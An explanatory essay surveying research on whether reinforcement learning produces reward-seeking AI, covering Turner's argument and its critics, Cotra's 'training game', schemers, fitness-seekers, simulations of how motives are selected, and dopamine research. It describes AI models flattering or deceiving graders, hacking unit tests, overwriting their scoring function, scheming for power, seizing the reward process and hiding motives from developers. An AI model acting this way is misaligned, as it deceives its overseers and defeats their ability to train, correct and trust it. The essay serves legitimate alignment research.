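Reward also accompanies success on every task, while trash cans matter only for cleaning. Turner acknowledges that if an agent trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen its thoughts about mazes. He replies that such training favours agents that want reward no more than agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the values that could lead an agent to do them.

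Whether an agent thinks about reward early in reinforcement learning also depends on its earlier training. A robot that starts with random weights has no concept of reward at first, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward. Turner has since accepted that reinforcement learning may reinforce thoughts about reward in such a model.

### An early accidental press

An agent might also press the button by chance. Turner agrees that if this happened early in training, credit assignment would make the agent more likely to press it again. How much this matters depends on how likely an accidental press is and how large an update it causes.

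As an illustration, suppose that an untrained policy presses the button with a probability of one in a million per episode. The chance of at least one press in 100,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. Over a million episodes it is about 63%, and over ten million a press is almost certain.

A single press may not change much. Suppose that the robot decides once per episode whether to press the button, and that a separate weight controls this decision. With the same learning rate of 0.4 and baseline of 0.5, a press that earns a reward of 1 increases the weight by about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which raises the probability of pressing from 1 in a million to about 1.2 in a million. If we ignore all other updates, the robot would need about 75 presses before it pressed the button in half of its episodes, which would take about 5.5 million episodes on average.

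If a press earned a reward of 100 instead of 1, a single accidental press would increase the weight by almost 40, and the robot would then press the button in nearly every episode. Engineers can prevent such jumps by capping the reward or the size of each update. PPO, one of the two algorithms Turner names as examples, is designed to stop the policy from changing too much at once. An accidental press is therefore most dangerous when it earns a much larger reward than ordinary work and the engineers haven't limited its effect.

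Some shortcuts to high reward are too complicated for an agent to find by accident. In the comments, Turner imagines that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, could get an enormous reward by performing a specific sequence of 300 actions. If it had ten options at each step, random play would find the sequence about once in 10^300 attempts. Turner uses the example to argue that agents often fail to get the most reward available, even in the situations they trained on.

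A robot that bumped into the button wouldn't have been thinking about reward, so the update would mostly strengthen the movement that hit the button. The robot would learn a habit rather than a desire, and it might keep making the same movement after someone moved the button. But Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices, so if the habit became general enough that the robot reliably pressed the button instead of cleaning, wherever the button was, it would count as one even if it had no concept of reward.

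To prevent such habits, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model the effects of pressing it. By then, he hopes, the AI will care about other things and decide against pressing the button. The delay only helps if the AI develops those other values before it starts to want reward. If it already wanted reward, understanding the button better would help it get more. Engineers would also have to judge when the AI understood the button well enough to have access to it, and Turner doesn't explain how they could tell.

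Engineers can run an automatic grader on a separate machine, but they can't isolate a human rater this way, so the model has a chance to influence the rater from the first episode.

### What Turner claims

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to "intrinsically and primarily" value their reward signal. This claim is narrower than the title suggests. It allows for an agent that seeks reward only as a means to something else, and so does not value it intrinsically, or one that likes reward for its own sake but cares more about other things, and so does not value it primarily.

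Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward. He thinks these will develop only after the agent has learned to care about other things, such as putting trash away, but he says he holds this view weakly.

His claim about wireheading is also conditional. He considers it unlikely unless someone can explain specifically how thoughts about obtaining reward would become primary factors in the agent's decisions. In 2022 he knew of no convincing explanation, but wrote that he would love to hear one. He also accepts that reward can be an agent's target, and that some reinforcement learning algorithm might reliably produce reward optimizers.

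Turner also believes that most practitioners treat reward as a measure of how good an outcome is, when they should treat it as a schedule for reinforcing behaviour. An exception is reward shaping, in which engineers add extra rewards to guide learning. For example, they might give the robot a small reward for moving towards a piece of trash because it would rarely reach the trash can by chance, even though they don't think the movement is valuable in itself.

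Turner therefore advises designers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and to think about what kind of agent each one would produce. This advice is hard to follow, and Turner admitted in the comments that he had little idea how to improve an agent's thinking by improving its reward function, because he didn't know how the reward function shapes that thinking.

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, though he still thinks its main lessons apply more widely. He writes that the choice of algorithm might affect whether agents come to value reward, but that reward remains a tool for shaping behaviour in any algorithm that uses it to make local updates. He makes an exception for systems that work mainly by searching through possible futures and ranking them by reward, as AIXI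 does. He does not include AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which searches through possible moves but uses a trained network to evaluate positions.

### Objections and replies

One commenter objected that the title conflates two optimization targets, the algorithm's and the trained policy's. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy to get more reward, so in an ordinary sense reward is the algorithm's target. The trained policy may have a different target or none, much as evolution selects for genetic fitness without making people pursue it. The commenter avoids talking about the "RL agent's" target because the phrase could refer to either, and predicted that most researchers would answer sensibly if asked about the algorithm and the policy separately.

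This objection is compatible with Turner's claim about trained policies. It disputes his view that the field is confused, and he partly conceded it. He had criticised a paper arguing that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. That claim could be true whether or not the resulting agent wants reward. After rereading the paper, Turner agreed that he had misunderstood part of it and had not tried hard enough to read other people's work charitably. He still thought the commenter underestimated how many people miss the distinction.

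Turner later gave the example of challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after Bengio's talk on reinforcement learning. A reader suggested that the two had misunderstood each other and that Bengio only meant that training searches for policies with high reward. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about how trained policies behave outside their training, and had cited Cohen and colleagues' paper on the next slide. Turner also reports that Bengio later seemed to back down, which left Turner unsure what Bengio believed. We have only Turner's account of this conversation, but Cohen and colleagues do predict that sufficiently advanced agents will intervene in their reward, so distinguishing what training searches for from what trained agents pursue does not settle the whole disagreement.

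Another commenter, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained networks that develop goals of their own, thought the paper already made Turner's basic point. Elsewhere in the comments, Turner wrote that few people had deeply absorbed his points, and that even some who called them obvious had not. The co-author also argued that whether we call reward an "objective" is a matter of terminology and doesn't change what we should expect a trained network to do. This is a fair criticism of Turner's claim about reward functions, but his prediction about what agents will value doesn't depend on the word.

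The commenter who distinguished the two targets also raised a more serious objection. Turner agreed with the commenter that sufficiently intelligent policies will understand reward and think about it. The commenter then argued that if reward becomes a strong instrumental value, it could plausibly become a terminal one too, unless the two kinds of value develop in very different ways.

Credit assignment provides little protection here. Suppose an agent often thinks "a high score will let me keep cleaning rooms". Each success strengthens the thought about scores, just as the pizza strengthened the thought of reward. It also strengthens the thought about clean rooms, as Turner could reply, but if high scores always help, the agent can skip that part and do equally well in training. Over time it might pursue high scores out of habit, without checking whether they still serve its original purpose.

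Other commenters questioned how Turner treats the burden of proof. One described a way that training could produce a reward optimizer, and thought it likely enough to deserve attention, though not guaranteed. The commenter asked how anyone would find such scenarios if they followed Turner's advice to stop focusing on the possibility. Steve Byrnes preferred to say that agents "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward, rather than that they "won't". This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to think that wireheading is unlikely.

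In a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi defended what he saw as its basic point, that updating an agent's cognition is completely different from giving it a terminal goal. He wrote that some people believe agents optimize reward by definition or by design, but that this claim needs an argument. He later retracted the review, partly because he was unsure of the technical details, and then decided the retraction was an overreaction.

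When he reinstated it, Järviniemi said that reward-seeking behaviour is "totally compatible" with Turner's point. He considered various forms of this behaviour very likely and cited Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic language model that had hacked unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. As with hard-coded test answers, this doesn't show what the model's goal was. Järviniemi was unsure how strategic such behaviour would become, but he thought there was a real possibility that future models would be well described as optimizing heavily for reward.

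## When thoughts about reward would be selected

Turner treats reward-seeking as one of many things that training could produce, and some researchers accept this and ask when it would. A model could earn the same high score because it wants reward, because it wants something that reward will help it get, or because it has learned a large set of useful habits. Which of these develops must therefore depend on features of training other than the score, such as what the model knew beforehand, how often its grader makes mistakes and how varied its tasks are.

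### The selection argument

Many people expect training to produce agents that seek reward. They reason that training strengthens whatever leads to high scores, and that an agent that tries to score highly will usually succeed.

Turner replies that the same argument would wrongly predict that people care above all about passing on their genes, since evolution selected our ancestors for doing so. But people want food, friendship and sex, and many of them use contraception. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red thing in it, training selects for reaching exits and for reaching red things just as strongly as for getting reward.

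This shows that the selection argument fails as a proof, but the comparison with evolution is less useful as a guide to what language models will want. For almost all of human history nobody had heard of genes, so nobody could have planned to spread them, whereas a language model can often predict what a grader will approve of. The maze example also depends on reward perfectly matching the exit, the kind of match that Christiano called an extremely strong condition. When a grader makes mistakes, selection favours an agent that can predict them.

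Another critic points out that researchers also select for reward, because they compare many training methods and keep the ones whose policies score best. A method that reliably produced agents with a slightly less rewarding goal would therefore tend to lose out. The critic guessed that Dreamer, an algorithm built to perform well across many domains, would produce maze-solvers that look more like reward maximisers than those a more basic method produced in an earlier experiment. Competition between methods makes small differences in score matter more, but it can't select between motives that score the same.

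### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, developed the selection argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer-based work and scores it using human judgement and automatic measures. By the end of training, Alex understands its graders at least as well as a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay marks. Cotra expects Alex to "play the training game", which means it would try to look as good as possible to its developers, including by looking safe, and would knowingly go against their wishes whenever that earned more reward.

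Her argument depends on mistakes in the feedback. If graders believe something false, Alex scores better by agreeing with them than by correcting them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have lost reward for reporting that the Earth orbits the Sun. Graders also tend to reward what they can easily see. If Alex manages a supply chain, it may get more reward for making deliveries slightly more efficient every day than for preparing for a rare shortage.

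Cotra expects that more careful graders, or traps that give Alex an opportunity to cheat, would improve Alex's everyday behaviour without removing its incentive to think about grading. Alex would gain by finding graders' remaining mistakes, or by estimating how likely a given task is to be a trap. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never met a case in training where it could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

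The advantage of playing the training game could be small. Suppose graders wrongly give no reward for honest work on 2% of tasks, and Alex can predict half of these mistakes and tell the graders what they want to hear. If everything else earns a reward of 1, honest work earns an average of 0.98 and playing the training game earns 0.99.

One commenter on Cotra's essay thought that such differences would put very little pressure on a model to value reward, because the model would have learned reliable ways to please people before it understood its situation, and these would keep working afterwards. Reward would differ from human approval only in rare events such as operator error. Cotra disagreed, arguing that in nearly every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about reward and being slightly less than forthright.

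Whether training selects for thoughts about reward probably depends on the task and the grader. A model has little to gain from studying its grader when the grader is a program that checks mathematical proofs, but a lot to gain when it is a person who rates essays.

Cotra limited her claim to how the model behaves in training. When Turner asked why a model would come to value reward terminally, she said she was agnostic about that. She claimed that a model able to work out what earns the most reward would come under pressure to use this ability. Turner answered that the model wouldn't use the ability unless it already wanted reward.

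A model probably doesn't need to want reward to think about it. It might think about its grader because it has read about graders, because the prompt mentions one, or because it is trying to work out what an unclear task requires. If those thoughts help it score higher, training can strengthen them.

### Different motives with the same score

A model could play the training game because it values reward on the current episode for its own sake, or because reward serves another goal. In one example from *Scheming AIs*, a model wants its designers to get raises and knows that its high scores will help them. Carlsmith worries most about a model whose goals extend beyond the episode. It might expect that scoring badly would leave it, or other AIs with similar values, with less power later. He calls a model that plays the training game to gain power a schemer.

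Carlsmith considers schemers the most frightening of these models, but he doesn't think the others are safe. A model that valued reward on the episode would plausibly try to take control of the reward process if that would get it more reward.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a more general account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. He traces how a model's actions affect what happens to the motives behind them. In a coding task, the actions affect how many tests pass and how highly a reward model (a network that scores outputs) rates the code. These results determine the reward, which affects how strongly training reinforces the computations that led to it. Those computations then influence how the released model behaves, which has further consequences, such as access to money or computers. Training favours a motive if pursuing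 it reliably leads to behaviour that training reinforces.

Suppose the date-conversion task from earlier has twenty tests, and one of them contains an error. A model that wants reward will pass the faulty test to get the extra mark. A model that wants power may pass it to avoid being retrained. A model that has learned to make every test pass will pass it for no further reason. All three score 1. A model that only wants to write a correct converter will fail the faulty test and score 0.95, even though it is the model the developers wanted.

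Mallen calls the first of these models a fitness-seeker. Fitness-seekers want reward or something causally close to it, such as influence over how the released model behaves. Schemers want a later consequence of that influence. A model might instead have what he calls a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motives, such as wanting to pass tests when coding and to flatter people when chatting, that together produce high-scoring behaviour. In the simplest form of his account, ideal versions of all three do equally well.

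Developers can sometimes make the intended motive score just as highly. They could correct the faulty test, or use "inoculation prompting", which means changing the instructions during training to ask for the behaviour that the grader rewards. If the model is told to make every test pass, even the faulty ones, a model that just follows instructions will also score 1. Training is then less likely to replace that motive with an interest in the grader.

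When several motives score the same, Mallen considers why training might still produce one more often than another. A general motive can guide a model through an unfamiliar task if the model can work out what the grader will reward. Each success then reinforces that motive, while success on an essay does not reinforce a habit specific to coding. Mallen compares this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising every passage. But habits take less reasoning to apply, and if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a model may need only one narrow motive for each.

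Mallen also thinks a schemer could turn into a reward-seeker. If high reward always serves its goal during training, it might gradually lose its reasoning about when to stop pursuing reward. But many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, and some people take this as a reason to expect schemers more often than fitness-seekers. Mallen doesn't say how much weight each consideration deserves, so he doesn't give a probability that a model will seek reward.

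He also doesn't expect training to find the highest-scoring motive every time. Current models probably finish training without trying some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, and much of their behaviour still reflects the text they learned from before reinforcement learning. A model could therefore finish training still motivated to do the task properly, even if it scores slightly less than a perfect fitness-seeker would.

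### Reward is not the only thing a fitness-seeker could want

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that if we take reward-seeking seriously, we should take several similar motives equally seriously. For example, a model might care about the rewards that follow its current action, rather than the reward for the whole episode. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, every action in the episode is followed by that same reward, so the two motives lead to the same behavior.

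The two might behave differently when they have a chance to wirehead. Taking control of a reward process would normally require many actions, and a model that cared only about its current action would have less reason to start a plan that took later actions to finish. Mallen thinks this could make such a model safer, but he doesn't rely on it, because the model might still cooperate with itself across actions.

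Episode length matters for a similar reason. A model that expects to be scored after writing a single program has little time to seize anything, but one that treats months of work inside a company as a single episode has far more opportunity.

A model might instead want to influence what the released system does, and give up reward to protect that influence. Developers could try to distinguish such a model from one that seeks reward by using what Mallen calls an "honest test". They would put the model in an isolated container, truthfully offer it control of its own training process, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about reward on the current episode should accept, even if it knew the developers would respond by retraining or discarding it. A model that wanted to influence the released system would refuse, to avoid being caught.

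The test works only if the model believes the offer. It might suspect that the developers would interrupt it as soon as it misbehaved. Training a model to pass could also teach it to distrust such offers rather than remove its interest in reward.

Developers select models for more than their reward during training. They also examine models before release, and one that openly wireheads is likely to fail. But if developers keep adjusting the training until nothing looks wrong, they may end up with a problem that is harder to notice, such as a model that hides its interest in reward or one that cares more about being released than about its score.

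In a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen concedes that his account omits some important influences. An advanced model might reflect on its goals and revise them, or acquire new ones from other AIs through shared memory and communication, much as culture shapes human motives. He thinks reflection might be the main cause of what AIs want.

He still considers the account useful in the short to medium term. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that misalignment in current models, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

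### What a language model knows before reinforcement learning

In 2022, Turner doubted that reward would become a model's main goal, partly because the model would learn about reward too late. He thought reward would probably have to enter the model's thinking early in reinforcement learning to become the main goal, but at that stage the model wouldn't yet know what reward was. He compared this to people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

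He no longer thinks this argument holds for language models, because they already know about reward from pretraining, when they learn to predict text. A pretrained model can think about reward from its first episode of reinforcement learning, and the training can reinforce those thoughts if they come before a high score.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, for two further reasons. A model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and act it out once it sees itself as a smart AI. He also thinks that giving language models particular priorities has proved easier than he expected, and that developers could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer without such encouragement.

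In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether text alone could have this kind of effect. They continued a model's pretraining on invented documents that described Claude, Anthropic's model, as a frequent reward hacker but didn't demonstrate the behaviour. The model became more inclined to seek reward, and in a coding test it sometimes overwrote the function that scored its work. Further training of the kind companies use to make assistants helpful removed the most severe behaviour, but some subtler effects remained.

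This shows that descriptions of AI can influence how a model behaves, but the documents were far more concentrated than anything in ordinary pretraining. It also makes reward-seeking harder to interpret, because a model that began to pursue reward after reinforcement learning might be imitating the AIs it had read about. Turner's predictions treat this as a separate question. Researchers could show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible by reproducing the reward-seeking in a model that had never read about AI, or by showing that it persisted after they removed the stereotype of the misbehaving AI.

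Pretraining can also work in the other direction, because the text contains many descriptions of honest people and helpful assistants, and developers can add more. Geodesic, a research group that studies models at the point where reinforcement learning begins, uses simple simulations to show why the starting mixture could matter.

Suppose a model fails a task in 90% of its attempts. In 6% it succeeds while thinking about how to help the user, and in 4% it succeeds while thinking about how to score well. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.1. In Geodesic's simulations, training changes the weight behind each way of thinking in proportion to

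probability of using it × (its reward − average reward)

This comes to 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 for thinking about the user and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 for thinking about the score. Both become more common, but thinking about the user grows faster because the model did it more often at the start. If we continue the calculation until only about 2% of attempts fail, thinking about the user accounts for about 89% of attempts and thinking about the score for less than 10%. If we swap the starting percentages, the final ones swap too.

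Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect. Chance can have the same result when two equally rewarding strategies start out equally common. Each training update depends on a limited sample of attempts, so the strategy that happens to appear more often in the first few samples can become more common and stay that way. Different runs of the same training process could then produce models with different motives.

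Starting out mostly honest protects a model less when cheating scores higher than honest work. In another simulation, honest work solves 80% of tasks and a cheating method always earns full reward. If the two start out equally common, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to work honestly, but switches to cheating with enough further training. When Geodesic simulated training with small random samples, some runs learned to cheat early on, even from starting points that had seemed safe.

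These simulations have only one task and a handful of possible behaviours, and Geodesic doesn't present them as proof that language models learn this way. As a demonstration in language models, it cites experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who trained models on a mixture of transcripts to give them several patterns of thinking, then found similar effects under reinforcement learning. Those models were artificial too, since the researchers built the mixture themselves.

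### A mathematical model of reward-seeking

Real training covers many tasks, and a model's skills improve along the way. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, includes both in a mathematical model of when reward-seeking would emerge. It roughly defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, as an end or a means, and acts on that reasoning. This definition is much broader than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

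The post sorts a model's attempts at a task by whether the model reasons about reward. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and let *s* be its expected reward when it does. Let *l* be its expected reward when it relies on "local skill", meaning whatever it has learned about doing the task without thinking about reward. Then

expected reward = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

Training can increase this by making the model reason about reward more often, use that reasoning better, or improve its local skill. *Physics of RL* gives each of these three quantities its own adjustable weight and converts the weight to a number between 0 and 1, using the same formula that set the litter-binning robot's probability of binning.

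If we increase *p* slightly, expected reward changes by (*s* − *l*) times the increase. A small change in the weight behind *p* changes *p* itself by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Multiplying these gives the pressure that training puts on the weight:

pressure on *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*)

If reasoning about reward earns no more than local skill, *s* equals *l* and the pressure is zero. This is the case Turner has in mind when he says that reward favours agents that do the rewarded activities as much as it favours agents that want reward. If *s* is greater than *l*, training makes reasoning about reward more common. If *p* is close to 0, this happens very slowly at first, because the model rarely tries such reasoning.

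The two skills improve in a similar way, except that each can improve only in the attempts that use it:

pressure on *s* = *p* × *s*(1 − *s*)

pressure on *l* = (1 − *p*) × *l*(1 − *l*)

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and its average reward is 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. The pressure on *p* is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The pressure on *s* is 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0024, and the pressure on *l* is 0.99 × 0.24, or about 0.238. Training therefore pushes about 100 times harder on local skill (*l*) than on skill at using thoughts about reward (*s*), even though attempts that include those thoughts currently earn more.

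In these equations, if all three weights are learned equally quickly, local skill reaches 0.6 after about 3.3 units of training time. By then *p* has risen only from 1% to about 1.003%. Once local skill is high enough that *s* − *l* is negative, training makes reasoning about reward less common. The model becomes good at the task before it has a chance to learn that thinking about the grader helps.

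Training can still select for reward-seeking on a single task. Reasoning about reward might have such a large initial advantage, or the task-specific skill might be so slow to learn, that this reasoning has time to become established. It could also start with no advantage but improve much faster. One commenter suggested that thinking about reward might lead a model to try better strategies, though it's just as plausible that thinking about the task would do so.

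### Why variety could matter

If the model trains on 100 tasks at once, every task could reinforce thoughts about reward, as Turner acknowledged, while only one would reinforce a trick for converting dates. In the extreme case, any improvement in reasoning about reward would carry over fully to every other task, and task-specific skills would not carry over at all.

Each task now benefits from what the model learns about reward on all 100 tasks. The pressure on *s* becomes 100 × 0.0024 = 0.24, about the same as the 0.238 on local skill. The pressure on *p* is also 100 times greater, at about 0.2. As *p* rises, the model reasons about reward more often and gets better at it faster. If we run the equations forward from the same starting point, the model reasons about reward in more than 90% of attempts within about seven units of training time.

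If only a tenth of each improvement transfers, the multiplier drops from 100 to 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Training would then still push local skill about nine times harder than skill at using thoughts about reward.

*Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, as long as reasoning about reward helps and transfers well. It also predicts that if thoughts about reward are rarer at first, training must be more varied before they dominate. In our example, if the model initially reasoned about reward in one attempt in 10,000, it would take about 10,000 tasks to balance the initial pressures on the two skills. The post plots the required number of tasks against the initial probability on logarithmic axes and gets roughly a straight line.

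The overall pattern was similar in further simulations of up to 10,000 tasks at a time, where the tasks varied in difficulty and similarity to one another. But these simulations again assumed that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skill, so they can't be used to test whether either assumption holds for language models.

The post acknowledges that several of its other assumptions are unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two categories, although a model might think about the grader for one sentence and the task for a hundred. It represents a model's general tendency to think about reward with a single number, and assumes that transfer between tasks is additive. It also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help the model when it is reasoning about reward. This last assumption biases the analysis against reward-seeking, because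 a model that knows how to program could use that knowledge to satisfy a grader.

One commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for extra reasoning. If a reward-seeker needed the same programming skill as other agents, thinking about the grader might not help enough to justify the extra reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between many tasks without being reward-seeking. A habit of working out what the user wants could transfer just as widely. If so, adding more tasks wouldn't necessarily favour thinking about reward over thinking about what the user wants.

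A reward-seeker in this model also need not wirehead. The post's author suggested in the comments that such an agent might consider what a good grader would reward and behave perfectly well. It might also behave very badly outside training. The equations describe how often an agent thinks about reward, but not which part of the reward process it cares about or what it would do with control over it.

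The post contains no experiments on language models. It proposes teaching small ones to reason about reward often enough for training to reinforce the habit, then training them on tasks where such reasoning is known to help. Researchers could then measure how fast the habit spreads and whether it transfers better than local skill. They would also need to check whether adding tasks has the predicted effect. Researchers have seen reward-seeking reasoning emerge in practice, but the prediction about variety remains a hypothesis until someone measures these things.

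### Conditions that would favour reward-seeking

On these accounts, the following conditions make it more likely that training will produce a model that seeks reward, and that the model will go on to wirehead:

- The model understands reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining on ordinary text already gives language models much of this knowledge.
- It sometimes uses that knowledge to choose its actions. Training can reinforce an existing thought more easily than it can create one, and descriptions of reward-seeking AIs may supply the first examples.
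- Thinking about reward raises its score. This is most likely when graders make predictable mistakes or when the instructions don't explain what they will check.
- It doesn't learn to do the task equally well by other means first. On an easy task, the advantage of thinking about the grader may disappear before the habit can spread.
- The habit transfers between tasks better than its competitors do, including general habits such as trying to understand what the user wants. Varied training favours reward-seeking only if this is true.
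- Training continues long enough for small differences in score to matter, and the model tries the behaviour that would exploit them.
- Developers fail to detect the motive before release, or respond in a way that teaches the model to hide it.
- For wireheading, the model must also care about the signal or its measurement, or need control of it to get something else. It would also need access to the reward mechanism and enough time to take control.

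## What human motivation shows

People are another source of evidence, because their brains also seem to learn partly from reward and we can observe what they end up wanting. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls people the strongest remaining evidence that an agent could value cognition-updating for its own sake. He writes that some people value it strongly, many seem to value it weakly, and people are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways. He concludes that we can't rule out artificial agents that value it strongly, though he doesn't consider this the default outcome.

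This inference works only if people want the updating itself rather than something that accompanies it. Human learning must also resemble the training of an artificial agent closely enough that a motive found in one could develop in the other. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Someone who takes cocaine gets pleasure, a surge of dopamine and a lasting change in the brain. Taking it again doesn't show which of these they wanted, if any.

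### Reward prediction error

The brain's closest counterpart to the multiplier in the policy-gradient rule is the reward prediction error. In its simplest form,

error = reward received − reward predicted

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × error

Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1 each time a light comes on. Its prediction starts at 0 and its learning rate is 0.2. The first drop produces an error of 1 and raises the prediction to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises it to 0.36. After ten drops the prediction is about 0.89, so another drop would produce an error of only 0.11. If the light then came on without juice, the error would be −0.89.

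Fuller models also count changes in the reward that the animal expects later:

error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

Once the monkey has learned what the light means, an unexpected light raises the value of its situation from 0 to nearly 1. The error now occurs when the light comes on, and the juice causes almost none.

Dopamine neurons behave much like this. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these neurons in macaque monkeys in 1997. The neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly, but not when the monkey expected it. If a visual signal came before the juice, they responded to the signal instead, and their firing dropped when the expected juice didn't come. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the size of the response also depends on the size of the error, although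 disappointments produce a narrower range of responses because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero.

The prediction error signal is distinct from pleasure. A cup of coffee that is exactly as good as you expected should cause no dopamine response as you drink it, but you can still enjoy it. If you wanted the prediction error for its own sake, you would do better to forget that the coffee was coming. People like pleasant surprises, but few try to keep their expectations low to have more of them.

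The brain also probably doesn't have a single reward signal for a person to want. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, describes other dopamine responses related to movement, motivation and the physical impact of a stimulus. He writes that the signals "seem to defy a simple unifying concept". Their mixture also varies by brain region. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* separates the part of the signal that reflects a stimulus's intensity from the part that reflects prediction error.

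### Wanting and liking

Addiction doesn't fit the idea that dopamine causes pleasure, which most researchers believed in the 1980s. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who study addiction, recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed it too. Repeated drug use can make dopamine systems more sensitive. If dopamine caused pleasure, people with addictions should enjoy their drugs more and need less of them, which nobody thought was an accurate description of addiction.

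Researchers measure pleasure separately from desire by putting a taste directly into an animal's mouth and recording its facial reactions. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that measuring how much an animal eats would mix the two, because the animal must first want to approach the food. Destroying dopamine neurons or blocking dopamine receptors changes how much animals seek and eat, but may not change their facial reactions. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on pleasure, similarly reports that raising dopamine makes rats run faster towards sweet food and work harder for it, but that altering dopamine doesn't reliably change liking in animals or people.

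Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the dopamine-driven urge rather than a considered desire for a goal. He traces liking to small "hotspots" in the brain, each about a cubic millimetre in rats. Injecting opioids and certain other chemicals there can double or triple an animal's signs of pleasure, but dopamine has no such effect.

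In one experiment he describes, rats learned that when a lever came through the wall, they would get a mouthful of water three times as salty as the ocean. They hated the taste and shrank from the lever. Researchers then gave them drugs that depleted their sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it, nibbled it and licked it before tasting the salt water again.

These rats had never enjoyed anything that came with the lever, so their sudden interest in it can't have been a habit strengthened by past reward. Their brains must have combined what they had learned about the lever with their body's new need for salt. Turner's account of values built up by reinforcement is therefore incomplete for animals, though this doesn't suggest that the rats wanted reward itself.

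People can also pursue a drug without feeling its effects. Berridge cites a study in which people with cocaine addiction worked for infusions of cocaine and chose them over salt water at doses too low for them to notice any pleasure or arousal. If we saw only their choices, we might conclude that they were seeking a pleasant experience.

Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents his theory that the same specification of a goal makes an animal both work for something and enjoy getting it. Rolls argues that this would be efficient, because genes would need to specify the goal only once. The two views are hard to tell apart in daily life, because people mostly enjoy getting what they want. They differ most over drugs and brain stimulation, the usual examples of human wireheading.

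### Rats that stimulate their own brains

The discovery that rats would work for brain stimulation began by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds was briefly shocking a rat through an electrode when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the experiment that followed. For three hours, Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent current into their brains. They then switched the current off for 30 minutes. They recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which each rat pressed the lever at least once. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed in 75% to 92% of intervals with the current on and in 6% to 21% with it off. At some other sites the current had no effect, and at others the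 rats avoided it.

Frequent pressing doesn't by itself show that a rat wants anything. If the current acts as a reward, it will strengthen whatever the rat has just done, much as an early accidental press could give the litter-binning robot a habit of hitting its button. To test whether the rats were merely acting on a compulsion in a small box, Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, made them run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run on the first day took over 100 seconds on average, and their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. They hadn't yet received any stimulation on those days, so they must have remembered where to find it.

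Olds also put a grid between two levers and gave the rats increasingly painful foot shocks when they crossed it. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach a meal. By this measure, Olds judged that the drive for stimulation was in some cases at least twice as strong as the drive for food.

How often rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access to the lever for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. So the common story that rats with electrodes press until they collapse is true of some sites but not others.

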